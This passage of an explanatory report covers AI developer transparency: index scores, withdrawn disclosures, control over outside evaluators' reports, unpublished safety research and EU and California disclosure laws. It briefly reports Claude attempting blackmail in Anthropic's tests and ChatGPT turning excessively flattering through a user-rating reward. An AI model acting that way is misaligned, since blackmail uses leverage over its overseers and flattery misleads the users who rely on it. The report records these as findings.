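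The scorers gave credit for disclosing how a company acquires data when it listed all the types of sources it used. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic the point because its system card lists public web pages, third-party data, paid contractors, users who agreed to share their conversations, and data Anthropic generated itself. DeepSeek said that V3's training data came from web pages and e-books. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* gives DeepSeek no point because the company didn't say whether it had collected the e-books itself or taken them from an existing dataset, and didn't fully explain where the extra data for R1 came from. Nobody answered a question on DeepSeek's code page asking for the name of its web crawler.

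DeepSeek might have scored higher if it had filled in the report itself. Companies that did so scored about twice as high on average as those that left it to the researchers, partly because they supplied facts that weren't in public documents. But Anthropic also left its report to the researchers, and it still scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek.

All four scores describe models that the companies have since replaced. DeepSeek earned its four compute points for R1 by disclosing the training time, the hardware, who owned the hardware, and how it divided its computing between teams. Its V4 report leaves out the chips and training time, so a new assessment might take away some of those points.

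### How much transparency fell

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. Most of the drop in 2025 came from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost only five or six points on average. Among them, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and the French company Mistral 37. The four newcomers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, and the company that led in 2024 with 85 points was no longer in the index.

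The indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team rewrote, split or merged others to make the remaining 36. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, even one as broad as "text generation", but now it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained. Some companies could therefore have lost points without disclosing any less.

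The clearest evidence of growing secrecy is that companies have stopped giving information they used to give. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs had said that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens but later gave no figure. Meta had published the number of chips it used, but for Llama 4 it gave only the total chip hours. It also released no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). Wan and colleagues picked these examples, so we can't tell from them how often companies withdraw information.

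### Checking what companies report

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Only four companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI but not Google or DeepSeek, reported the results of risk tests when they released their models.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card for it until April. The card was only a few pages long and didn't mention the framework Google uses to test for dangerous abilities. British lawmakers criticized the delay because Google had publicly promised to release such information. Google's hurry to release the model is a more likely reason for the delay than protecting trade secrets, since the same card would have revealed no more to rivals in March than in April.

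Chinese developers publish even less about risks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, along with Meta and xAI, in a lower group with major gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment. Z.ai reported no results on cyberattack tests for its model GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, ran such tests and found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Without CAISI's tests, the public would have known little about how useful GLM-5.2 might be to an attacker.

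Some Chinese safety testing is also only partly public. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. Its tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers therefore can't use them to decide which model to avoid, though regulators can still learn that a problem is common.

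Open weights make outside tests easier, because the developer can't refuse access, change the model during testing or withdraw it. But weights don't show what data the model was trained on. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, requires open-source AI to come with information about its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none met this requirement.

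A safety framework is a document in which a company says what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical limits, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the decision. Readers can't check whether a company has kept a promise to stop at an "unacceptable" level of risk unless the company says how it measures that level.

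### Who controls an evaluator's report

Outside evaluators can see information that a company won't make public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they would let evaluators work inside their companies, with access similar to an employee's. A letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton then set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence".

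Both companies were privately seeking control over what evaluators published, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. To keep evaluators from taking secrets to a rival, the companies discussed having their own staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone who was evaluating one laboratory from working at another at the same time. But the second rule would make it harder for one person to compare two laboratories' safety practices.

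*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) cites two sources who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed confidential details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

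If an evaluator can disclose that OpenAI cut a large part of a chapter, readers know to be cautious about that chapter. If Anthropic can refuse approval, a critical report might never appear, and readers wouldn't know it existed. Neither company has published enough of its contracts for outsiders to see how often such cuts or refusals happen.

Some cuts to outside evaluators' public reports would be hard to avoid even if everyone acted in good faith, because the cause of a safety problem is often a training method. When ChatGPT became excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI traced the fault to a new reward based on users' ratings. An outside evaluator who found the same fault would need to describe the reward to explain the danger, and OpenAI could reasonably call the reward a trade secret. One solution would be to give a regulator the full explanation and the public a shorter one that states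 the danger, the strength of the evidence and the subject of anything removed.

Evaluators also depend on the companies for work. Anthropic chose and pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to accept cuts to its report, whatever its current contract allows. Reuters reported that some experts worried about the companies' power to choose evaluators, particularly since no law or agreed standard governs the reviews.

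### Safety research that stays inside laboratories

Laboratories also leave some of their research on making models safer unpublished. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of OpenAI's safety work had not been published. Often the reason is harmless, such as the time it takes to write a paper. But a company might also keep a good technique to itself so that it can advertise a safer product, or hide a finding that makes its model look bad. After Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude had attempted blackmail in tests, many news articles treated the behaviour as a fault specific to Anthropic's models. Other companies may have concluded that they are better off not publishing such findings.

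Keeping safety techniques secret does more damage than keeping ordinary methods secret, because an accident at one laboratory can harm everyone. Suppose five laboratories each have an independent 4% chance of a serious accident in a year, and one of them finds a technique that halves the risk. The chance of at least one accident falls from 18.5% to 16.8% if that laboratory keeps the technique secret, and to 9.6% if all five use it.

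The main objection to publishing safety research is that it can also make models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began partly as a way to make AI systems do what people want. It then helped turn language models into useful chatbots, which brought in the money for larger models. Work on supervising models that are better than their supervisors raises the same problem, because a method that finds subtle mistakes in a model's answers can also train the model to make fewer of them. If publishing the technique in the example above also sped up development enough to double each laboratory's risk to 8%, halving that risk would only return all five to 4%, and publication would have brought no benefit.

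The answer therefore depends on the kind of research. A new way to detect deception in a finished model would help other laboratories make their models safer, but would improve those models' capabilities less than a better training reward would. A report of a dangerous behaviour usually helps rivals even less, unless it includes instructions for causing the behaviour. Claims of competitive harm deserve the most suspicion in these cases. When research clearly improves both safety and capabilities, nobody has a reliable way to estimate which effect is larger.

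Laboratories could share a technique privately instead of publishing it, for example through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This would reduce duplicated work among the members and keep the technique from people who might misuse it. But DeepSeek and university researchers wouldn't have it either, and independent scientists couldn't check whether it worked.

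### University research

University researchers can study a closed model only through the company's service. They can't inspect its training data or keep a copy of the model, so once the company withdraws a version, nobody outside can repeat an experiment on it. Access can also depend on the company's goodwill. Wan and colleagues credited five companies, including Anthropic and Google but not OpenAI or DeepSeek, with disclosing that they give outside researchers free use of their models.

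Many researchers use open-weight models instead. Most of the groups that tried to reproduce R1's training, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen. This gives researchers access to a model, but its training data may still be undisclosed. If Qwen's pre-training data included a test's questions, a new method might appear to teach the model mathematics when it only helped it recall the answers. The researchers could then publish the method in good faith as an improvement and mislead everyone who built on it.

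Researchers and executives discussed the problem at Open Frontier, a one-day meeting in San Francisco on 30 June 2026. The Laude Institute, founded by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, organised it. According to *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026), participants worried that a few closed laboratories were collecting too much of the field's talent, computing and data. Konwinski argued that open research mattered for democracy as well as for science, and told participants that their own decisions would determine whether the frontier closed.

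Universities may find talent harder to keep than chips or training data. A public fund could buy chips for a university, and a non-profit such as Ai2 can publish its training data, but students lose the chance to learn from a professor who moves to a closed laboratory. Nobody has measured how much secrecy in particular has harmed university research. Higher pay and larger computers would attract researchers to companies even if the companies published everything.

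### What the law requires

Three laws now require some AI developers to publish information about their models.

| Law | Who must comply | What the public gets | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | A summary of the training data and a way to find the developer's copyright contact | The exact mixture, filtering code and training settings |
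| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Basic facts about each new model and, from the larger companies, a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Architecture, data, training methods and any trade secrets in the safety documents |
| California's AB 2013 | Developers that offer generative AI to people in California | A general description of the training data | Proportions, filtering code and training settings |

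The official template for the EU's summary requires developers to name large public datasets and list the websites from which they collected the most text, but lets them give the total amount of text in very broad ranges. The top range starts at 10 trillion tokens, so the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would appear only as "more than 10 trillion". The summary would help a publisher find out whether a developer had copied its website but wouldn't tell a rival how to mix the data. A novelist whose book was in a private collection might learn nothing. Regulators have had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

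Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 confirms that Anthropic trains on some data from its users, which can include conversations that they send feedback about or choose to share. This answers the user's question in the first table without revealing anything about the architecture.

The EU also lets regulators see more than the public. Developers must write technical documentation that covers the model's architecture, number of weights, training process, compute and energy use. The EU's AI Office can ask to see it but must keep trade secrets confidential. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model poses what the law calls systemic risk, but they must still publish a summary of their training data.

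SB 53 deals mainly with catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish how they assess these risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and details that might endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full version for five years. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in immediate danger, but the state doesn't have to make those reports public.

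AB 2013 requires more disclosure about data. A developer must disclose the sources or owners of its datasets, whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information, whether it bought or licensed them, when it collected them and whether it used synthetic data. But the law requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't say how detailed that has to be. One developer could comply by naming its main sources, and another by describing them in a few general phrases.

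Some of the rules depend on training compute, which companies rarely publish. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴, just below that threshold, and post-training might have pushed the total above it. The model is far below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶, even though DeepSeek said its reasoning was only months behind the frontier. Outsiders have to rely on the companies and regulators to say which rules apply to Claude, Gemini and GPT.
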